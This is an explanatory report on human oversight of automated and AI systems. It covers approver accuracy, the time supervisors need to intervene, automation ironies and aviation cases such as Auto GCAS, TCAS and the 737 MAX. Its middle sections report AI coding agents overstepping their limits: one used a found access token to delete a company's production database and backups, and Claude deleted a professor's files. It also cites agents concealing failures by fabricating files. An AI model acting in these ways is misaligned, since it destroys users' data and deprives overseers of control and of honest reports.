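A court could not reliably pick out the best tenth of judges and let only them override, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, even with hundreds of cases each. Most organisations have far less data on their approvers. The judges also had little chance to learn anything new, because they generally decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A fuller hearing might have helped more of them, though the study did not test that.

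Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar average result among recruiters at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work comparable to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and recruiters could hire against the rating. The test was useful, since workers hired after it was introduced stayed about 25% longer. Recruiters who made more exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, got worse results. A recruiter whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, compared with recruiters at the same location choosing from similar applicants.

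The recruiters might have had good reasons that the test could not measure, so Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but hired in a later month. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red applicant, respectively. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. The exceptions also did not seem to bring in more productive workers, at least at the six firms that recorded output per hour.

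The data did not include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held, however, when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. Angelova and colleagues found a group of judges who beat the algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues did not identify a similar group of recruiters, but they caution that some recruiters may have valuable private information. They also expect human judgment to be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

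In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing them an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own information, which counts shared evidence twice. A radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray share much of their evidence, so their agreement proves less than agreement between two separate tests would.

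Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is better to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI. This is an argument against having radiologists approve every AI reading. Breast-screening trials, covered under "How to decide which actions need approval", have tested ways to divide this work.

In all three settings, people could challenge the machine's advice, and they did challenge or discount it, but most had no way to tell when it was wrong. Encouraging approvers to be more sceptical would lead to more refusals, but not necessarily better ones. Giving approvers relevant facts that the machine does not have seems more promising, based on how the radiologists and the best judges performed.

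### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than people alone when they outperformed AI, but worse than AI alone when AI outperformed people.

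The comparison is demanding. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the pair 85%, the result counts as a loss even though the pair did better than the person alone. But the comparison is the right one for an employer deciding whether to add an approver to a working system, because the alternative is to let the system run alone.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the average describes older systems and is not a forecast. AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, an approver who sees only what the machine sees will now improve fewer kinds of decision than in 2023. The pattern is weaker evidence about approvers who know something the machine does not, since most of their value comes from that knowledge rather than greater general ability.

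The 2026 version of the radiology experiment attributes some of the average loss to specific errors in how people combine two sources of evidence. Training or a better display might reduce these errors. The bail study, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, shows that a minority of people can add value even when average performance is poor. An organisation that measured only its approvers' average performance could abolish the approval step and lose the minority who improve decisions.

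### What a catch rate leaves out

Defenders of approval can object that catch rates are the wrong measure because they leave out an approver's other contributions. An approver may also prevent bad proposals from being made, contribute local knowledge and take responsibility for the outcome.

Deterrence is the hardest benefit of approval to dismiss. An employee who knows that a manager will read an expense claim is less likely to pad it. The manager may then catch nothing for years, so counting catches would miss this benefit entirely. A software agent isn't deterred this way, but the people who build and configure it may take more care if refusals come back to them, and they can use each refusal to correct the agent. An organisation could look for deterrence by comparing how many bad proposals arise with and without an approval step. The effect should be smaller where approvers rarely refuse.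 Random checks can also deter, so an organisation may not need to approve everything.

The benefit of local knowledge can be partly measured. When a judge knows something relevant that the algorithm doesn't, and uses it well, there is less misconduct at the same release rate. The bail study found this benefit in one judge out of ten. This measure would miss knowledge that an approver passed on earlier, for example by telling the refund agent's developers that a supplier had shipped a faulty batch. Passing on such knowledge is useful, but the person could do it without approving each refund.

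Responsibility is separate from accuracy. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to answer for a decision to detain, even if an algorithm would have made fewer mistakes. But signing off on a decision does not give the approver control over it. Olson describes a "double bind" in which an operator is responsible for a system but lacks the authority to take every necessary action, and cites research from several fields that links this split to poor performance. An approver who has formal authority but only a few seconds and the machine's own summary to work from is in a similar position. The organisation can then blame the approver for a bad decision, even though the approval step gave the person harmed little protection.

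## Whether supervisors can intervene in time

On-the-loop control protects against a harmful action only if the supervisor can stop or reverse it before the harm becomes permanent:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Takeover time and the time available to intervene both start when the system goes wrong, so a supervisor who reacts within seconds of an alarm can still be too late if the alarm took ten minutes to sound.

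The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explains in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators can shut down an industrial process by hand if it can run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that can fail within seconds, such as a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the plant.

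Supervisors can intervene too late even when their average takeover time is shorter than the time to harm. Suppose harm becomes permanent after 90 seconds and takeover takes 60 seconds on average. If takeover times vary as widely as the review times in the queue model above, more than a fifth of interventions will come too late.

The time a supervisor needs to act is easy to underestimate. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, lists authority, skill and willingness among the things a supervisor needs to intervene, and treats whether the intervention is feasible as a separate matter. If a supervisor has to phone a manager for permission or look for a password, those minutes add to the takeover time.

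### One deletion with two deadlines

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had found an access token on a developer's machine and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the cloud company that stored the data. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that deletions sent through the company's interface for programs took effect immediately and could not be undone. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it.

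Suppose a supervisor needs 10 minutes to notice that a database has gone, 20 to find out why and 5 to restore it. A takeover time of 35 minutes is too slow for the program interface, where the data disappeared in seconds, but easily fast enough for the website, where deletions could already be reversed for 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the program interface would also be reversible for 48 hours. This gave people two days to correct a mistake, without making supervisors faster or agents more careful.

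A two-day undo window can still be too short. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at six on a Friday evening and nobody checks until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed. The window has to be longer than the longest gap between checks plus the time a supervisor needs to understand the problem and act.

An undo function also has to keep working after the mistake. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as its live data, so one command wiped both. Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS could not have counted on that. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes during a page-renumbering task. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, Baude got the files back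 only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

Restoring the data does not give customers back the 30 hours of service they lost, and some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, cannot be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks and kill switches may not work for agents that take irreversible actions.

Some harm builds up gradually, so the supervisor's deadline depends on how much loss the organisation can bear. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that a coding agent deleted the files. At a steady rate, that is about 466 files a second. If a supervisor had halted the agent after 30 seconds, about 14,000 files would already have been gone. To keep the loss to 1,000, the supervisor would have had to act within about two seconds. Knight Capital's trading losses, described under "Evidence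 from financial trading", also grew while people looked for the cause.

### Why better automation slows the supervisor down

Improving a system usually makes it fail less often. It can also lengthen every part of the takeover time.

Noticing a problem takes longer than dealing with it because people are bad at watching for rare events. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Less happens on the display as the system becomes more reliable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the first visible sign comes late. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. In the drone experiment described earlier, noticing a problem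 took more than three times as long as dealing with it.

Supervisors take longer to understand a situation when they have not been making the decisions. People who run a plant by hand build up a picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge reports that they may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get this feel for the process. A supervisor responding to an alarm at an automated plant has to act without that picture or spend time building it.

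Psychologists call this picture "situation awareness". In *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects it. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, and then made the system fail. Lower awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. The level of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working through information to passively receiving it. If so, putting more information on a supervisor's screen will only partly make up for the lack of involvement.

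Supervisors take longer to act when their manual skills have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge describes experienced operators moving a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and then has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Yet operators usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would never have that experience.

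Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They expect people who delegate their work to agents to lose the judgment needed to check it. They also reply to the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a sequence of actions that the user must follow as it happens. The difference is real, but most of their evidence comes from older automation, studies of chatbot use and developers' own accounts, and it does not measure how takeover time changes over months of supervising agents. "Evidence from AI coding agents" covers how often users interrupt their agents.

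### Where the loss sets in

More automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

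The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (the measure fell with every step up in automation) to +1 (it rose with every step).

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

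The benefit in routine operation is the most consistent result. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and two experiments found much higher workload with more automation. Five experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain. Because the method used ranks, it shows how consistently performance got worse but not by how much, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how many seconds a supervisor will lose.

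The sharpest loss came when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that made this change, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. Some of the six did not measure performance after a failure, so the −0.90 figure is based on very few results. This fits what Endsley and Kiris found, since people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation.

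This boundary comes before the one between in the loop and on the loop. On the ten-level scale, the computer suggests a single option at level 4, but the person keeps the power to approve until level 6. People need to make some of the choices themselves to stay ready to take over, so an approver who only accepts or rejects the machine's choice may be as poorly prepared for a sudden takeover as a supervisor is.

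Two smaller experiments suggest that carrying out the action also helps. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that automating the execution of a task helped during normal operation, but that people recovered better from failures when they still took part in the execution. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled weapon release than when the computer did everything.

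The trade-off may be weaker among experts in real workplaces. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator and found no trade-off. On their measure, awareness improved with more automation. In their reply to another critic, they also doubt that experimental data can predict performance in complex systems, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable.

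Wickens and colleagues object that the fault in the simulator was a stuck valve in the plant, not a failure of the software that guided the operators. That software kept working, and since it was there to help people manage faults, it could well have helped with this one. The awareness measure also recorded whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current values. These are good reasons to doubt that the simulator study refutes the effect. But evidence from real workplaces is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

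Even if the effect is real, more automation can be worth having. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors a year and its supervisor stops 90 in time, so 10 do harm. A better version makes 20 errors, but its supervisor, who has had less practice, stops only 8, so 12 do harm. If the better version made only 10 errors and the supervisor stopped 4, 6 would do harm. The organisation would then be safer than with the original system, while relying much less on its supervisor.

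### Too early or too late

To intervene in time, a supervisor must first know that an intervention is needed. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied how hard that can be to decide. They examined a proposal called "free flight", under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would stop directing each flight and step in only for exceptions.

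Since no such system existed, Dekker and Woods invented incidents for it. They brought together an airline pilot, a flight dispatcher and four working controllers, who had nearly 14 years' experience on average. The group studied mock pages from future rulebooks, then worked through the incidents on radar pictures. In the incident they describe in detail, two streams of traffic are about to cross when one aircraft loses its radio and stops reporting its altitude. It has just announced a climb, and nobody knows how high it will go or whether it will land nearby or continue to its home base.

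The controllers considered progressively weaker interventions and found a problem with each.

| Proposed intervention | The group's objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart | A "mad scramble" for the controller, and perhaps twice the spacing needed |
| Have every pilot announce each manoeuvre first | Too many messages during an emergency |
| Take control of only the nearest aircraft | Those behind would still steer themselves, which could bring aircraft together |
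| Warn pilots about the silent aircraft | Nobody could tell them what it would do |

The controllers were responsible for handling exceptions, but in the end they talked themselves out of handling this one. One asked whether they had to do anything, and another said the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays.

Dekker and Woods call the timing of an air traffic controller's intervention a double bind. A controller who steps in early doesn't know which aircraft the problem will affect and so has to restrict many of them. This gives up the extra capacity that free flight was meant to provide, overloads the controller and annoys pilots who see no reason for the restrictions. Waiting brings better evidence but leaves time to direct only a few aircraft, which need detailed instructions while the situation is getting worse. By the time the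 controller has enough evidence to justify stepping in, it may be too late for intervention to help.

Supervisors also have to judge whether the automation, or the people they have delegated to, will cope without help. Dekker and Woods use the word "exception" only for cases where the automation or those people won't cope alone. They cite a 1976 report on Dutch steelworks in which supervisors of new automatic controls often let faults grow because they could not tell whether the machine was already correcting a fault or how their own actions would interfere.

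Supervisors may not learn from experience when to intervene. A close call encourages them to step in earlier next time. But when they intervene early, they cannot find out whether they needed to, so they may gradually go back to waiting longer, until another close call prompts them to act earlier again.

The study had six people work from still pictures with no time limit, so it cannot be used to estimate how often real controllers would face this dilemma or how many seconds they would need. The result is more striking because these skilled people had time to talk and still could not agree on an intervention. Other incidents in the series, including turbulence and a loss of cabin pressure, produced the same trade-offs. Dekker and Woods say that training cannot remove the dilemma, but they did not test this.

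### Testing the remedies

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the standard remedies of training, procedures and design can make a problem worse. Each remedy needs to be checked for whether it improves the part of the time condition it is supposed to improve.

Better alarms help supervisors notice problems sooner, but do less to help them understand what is wrong. Bainbridge considers alarms essential for rare events, but points out that somebody must then notice when the alarm system fails, and that a mass of flashing lights confuses operators. Dekker and Woods add that with a fixed threshold, the double bind over when to intervene becomes a problem of when the alarm should sound. A low threshold triggers the alarm before the controller can tell whether the problem is real, while a high one leaves the controller to take over a situation that is already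 deteriorating.

**Regular manual practice** is meant to help operators understand a problem and act on it faster. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, training on a simulator. Operators may welcome the practice. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching to manual control. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want people who oversee AI agents to do some of the underlying work unaided.

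Switching between manual and automatic control within a session may not be enough to keep supervisors ready to intervene. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* reports a test with 30 people in which the share of time under automation affected awareness and performance much less than the level of automation did. The test did not examine whether manual practice preserves skills over months or years, which is the stronger argument for switching.

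**Automatic pauses** give a slow supervisor more time by postponing the harm. Bainbridge calls automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where stopping is simple and cheap. But an aircraft in flight cannot just stop, and the driverless taxis that froze in San Francisco blocked traffic. For software agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding only the risky action and the steps that depend on its result, while unrelated work continues. The refund agent could pause one $900 payment and carry on with the others, but the clerk would be back in the loop for that payment, with the resulting delays and approval fatigue.

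**Systems that ask for help** could let supervisors intervene earlier. Dekker and Woods want automation to report continuously how hard it is working to keep control, so that a supervisor can investigate a problem before the machine reaches its limit. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, similarly calls for systems that tell pilots and controllers their state and what they are about to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends mechanisms that make agents pause and request human input, since people cannot approve every step of a long task.

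A system's request for help has to come in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent asks after an irreversible action, the person is notified but has no control. The system must also recognise that it is in trouble and report this honestly. The Waymo cars that drove past ramp closures did not recognise it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. Asking for help is therefore useful alongside independent alarms and undo functions, but it is a poor replacement for them.

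Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors to see whether the person catches them. People who miss too many would get a break, a change of task or retraining. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Bainbridge also cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Occasional planted errors should damage trust less than frequent ones, and an organisation can use them to measure takeover time directly. The shop could slip a harmless wrong refund into the payment list once a month and time the clerk from the payment to the halt. If the clerk takes twelve minutes and customers can withdraw the money after five, the shop needs to hold payments for longer.

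## Evidence from aviation

In the survey of 206 airline pilots described earlier, most wanted automation to get their approval before acting, though this preference was weaker when time was short. Many had reason to be cautious, since 78.2% reported that automation had surprised them, and a substantial number had found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. Olson cites a study of pilots in computerised cockpits in which more than 75% of the reported override problems involved reprogramming the automation rather than taking over by hand.

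Preferences do not show which arrangement is safer. Collision avoidance gives better evidence, because designers have tried systems that warn the pilot, systems that instruct the pilot to manoeuvre, and systems that fly the manoeuvre automatically.

### Ground warnings and automatic recovery

A fighter pilot who loses consciousness or becomes disoriented can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 people this way between 1992 and 2004, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

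Engineers first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force's research on automatic collision avoidance, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six manual warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning, and a disoriented one might respond wrongly. The systems also tended to warn too early, so pilots learned to ignore them or switched them off.

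Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, credit terrain warnings with significantly reducing crashes into terrain across aviation, although they think the gains have levelled off. Warnings have been less effective in fighters, which manoeuvre hard at low altitude. This leaves pilots less time to respond and makes it more likely that they cannot respond at all.

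The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It takes control when a crash is imminent and hands control back afterwards. Its computer repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to place the aircraft on a digital terrain map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery consists of a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
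3. It scans the terrain ahead and builds a profile from the highest point at each distance.
4. It compares the predicted path with the profile, allowing for errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction. If the two touch, it starts the recovery.

The trigger is therefore the last moment at which a recovery would still work, and that moment does not correspond to a fixed altitude. An aircraft descending at 200 feet per second takes five seconds to lose 1,000 feet, while one descending at 1,000 feet per second takes one second. A trigger set at 1,000 feet could interrupt the pilot of the slower aircraft needlessly and come too late for the pilot of the faster one.

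To find out how long the system should wait, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. Niedober and colleagues report that an automatic recovery was acceptable if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground, and that anything earlier counted as a nuisance. The engineers called this 1.5 seconds the "nuisance budget" and had to fit all the system's errors into it. Burns told Air Force Magazine that they designed the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, too little for a pilot to recover unaided.

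Given these numbers, Auto GCAS cannot wait for the pilot's approval. A request for approval would have to reach the pilot several seconds earlier, when a pilot in full control would still consider it a false alarm. Auto GCAS would then have the same problem as the warnings it was meant to improve on.

Niedober and colleagues asked people who had tested Auto GCAS for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in the system, using the ten-level scale. Of the test pilots, 65% chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the person, as did 80% of the engineers. Few people took part, and they knew the system well, so the result is weak evidence about pilots in general. It is consistent with the airline survey, in which pilots were more willing to let the automation act first when time was short.

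Auto GCAS also reverses the usual roles, in that the pilot flies while the computer monitors and intervenes only if the pilot does not. A human supervisor would struggle to do the same job. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a 2016 training flight in Arizona in which a student passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. The instructor, in another F-16, saw the dive and repeatedly radioed "Two recover." The student was less than four seconds from death when the system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. The instructor had recognized the problem in time but could not control the student's aircraft.

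### How much override to leave the pilot

Pilots keep several kinds of control over Auto GCAS. They can switch it off. They can also pull up before it acts, because two arrowheads on the display in front of them move together as a recovery approaches. Once a recovery has begun, they can end it or pull harder than the computer does. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic manoeuvre alone would have.

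Letting pilots interrupt an automatic recovery can make it less effective. A document from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR quotes Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the programme, on tests of an early version that pilots could always override. During some recoveries, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude because of an override lasting 0.3 seconds. The test team concluded that total override would give pilots less protection. The F-16s in service still let the pilot end a recovery at any time, according to DefenceTalk. This is defensible because the computer could be wrong in a situation nobody tested, but a disoriented pilot can use the same control to stop a correct recovery.

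The designers also limited what the system may do. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) lists the design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Because preventing collisions comes last, the computer should manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Shapiro reports that in the flight tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

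### The record of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. He gave this count at a conference covered in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) on 2 December. The count may be several years old, because Lockheed Martin gives the same total on an undated web page that refers to June 2019 as a future date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

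In 2012 the Air Force expected the system to save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the fleet. Even by an old count, it has already saved more than 10 people and close to 14 aircraft.

A count of saves is weaker evidence than a fall in the crash rate, because someone has to judge that each aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground. The company that helped develop the system is also among those publishing the total. The judgment is hard to dispute in the case of the unconscious student. A conscious pilot might have pulled up unaided, although the system activates when very little time remains to do so. A full evaluation would compare crashes per flight hour before and after 2014 and include crashes the system failed to prevent.

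According to Shapiro, the Air Force halted the Auto GCAS programme in the 1990s on the basis of data about disoriented pilots. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study he had received listed accidents without the hours flown. Once he added the hours, it was clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft. Skoog's slides give a lower return of 23 to 1.

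Pilots could also offset some of the safety gain by taking more risks. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, warn that a pilot who expects the system to always step in may fly more aggressively, using the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground to go. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. The pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree, but the interviews suggested that the arrowheads could change how they flew.

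Even so, use of the system is spreading. The US Air Force put it on the F-35 in 2019, Israel will fit it to its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin installing it on two types of carrier jet, according to Aviation Week.

### Orders that a pilot carries out

Collision avoidance between airliners divides the work differently. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. The two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

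On most airliners, a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. The pilot is therefore in the loop by the causal test, but has little discretion, because international rules require pilots to follow the order unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The designers assumed a pilot would begin to respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

Pilots often don't respond to collision-avoidance orders as the system's designers assumed they would. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes an analysis of radar data from the Boston area in which only 13% of responses met that assumption. In 63% of cases pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they went the opposite way. Some of those who went the opposite way could probably see the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to comply.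 They may have been right about their own case, but an aircraft that moves against its order can undo the other crew's manoeuvre.

That happened over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone system. German controllers saw the danger on their own screens but could not get through by phone. The final report of Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2004), gives the sequence:

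| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both aircraft descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
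| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people aboard |

The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend without knowing that TCAS had ordered them to climb. The copilot pointed out the TCAS order, but the crew kept descending. The BFU blamed air traffic control's late and incorrect separation of the aircraft and the crew's decision to keep descending against TCAS. It also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew lacked clear guidance. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

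In this case an extra human check made the system less safe. Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS orders could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed the same source. When people and machines can both give orders, someone must decide in advance which takes priority, because a crew with 36 seconds left cannot work it out.

Airbus went further and connected TCAS to the autopilot. European regulators approved this for the A380 in 2009, and Airbus has since offered it on other models. If the autopilot is on, it flies the ordered manoeuvre while the pilots watch. A pilot who is flying by hand gets guidance on the display for following the order. The pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time, so they are on the loop. Flying the manoeuvre automatically removes the slow and weak responses seen in the Boston data. It might not have saved the aircraft at Überlingen,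 because a crew determined to obey the controller could have disconnected the autopilot and descended anyway.

### When the automation is wrong

Auto GCAS and TCAS help when a person fails to act correctly, but automation can also act wrongly, and pilots may be unable to correct it in time.

An Airbus A300 crashed this way at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. According to Olson, the copilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot adjusted the trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down, to make the aircraft climb, while the pilots pushed the nose down to land. They did not understand what was working against them, and the autopilot's design at that time did not let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

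The Boeing 737 MAX had a related fault. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to improve the aircraft's handling when its nose was unusually high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Although the aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle, MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. A pilot could counter it with a trim switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the manuals it gave pilots.

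Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not trim against it strongly enough. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after another faulty reading set off MCAS. That crew did cut power to the electric trim, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying fast and they could not correct the trim by hand.

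Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to supervise MCAS. Boeing's engineers classed an unwanted activation as a manageable fault because they expected crews to recognise it as runaway trim and respond within seconds. The Indonesian investigators found that this assumption followed industry guidelines but was wrong, and that it had led Boeing to consider reliance on a single sensor acceptable.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, gives one reason why testing did not disprove the assumption. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. In the real flights, that fault also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the airline crews had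 to diagnose several problems that seemed unrelated, while the test pilots had only one.

The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. The guidelines assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. One session with one pilot cannot establish a typical takeover time, but it showed that four seconds was not a safe upper limit.

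How much blame the crews share is still disputed. The US safety board and its French counterpart accepted that MCAS contributed to the Ethiopian crash, but objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. Better crew performance might have saved that flight, but a safety case has to hold for the crews who will face the fault, including tired and inexperienced ones.

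The redesign US regulators approved in 2020 made the aircraft much less dependent on a quick response from the pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and it cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can correct by pulling back on the column.

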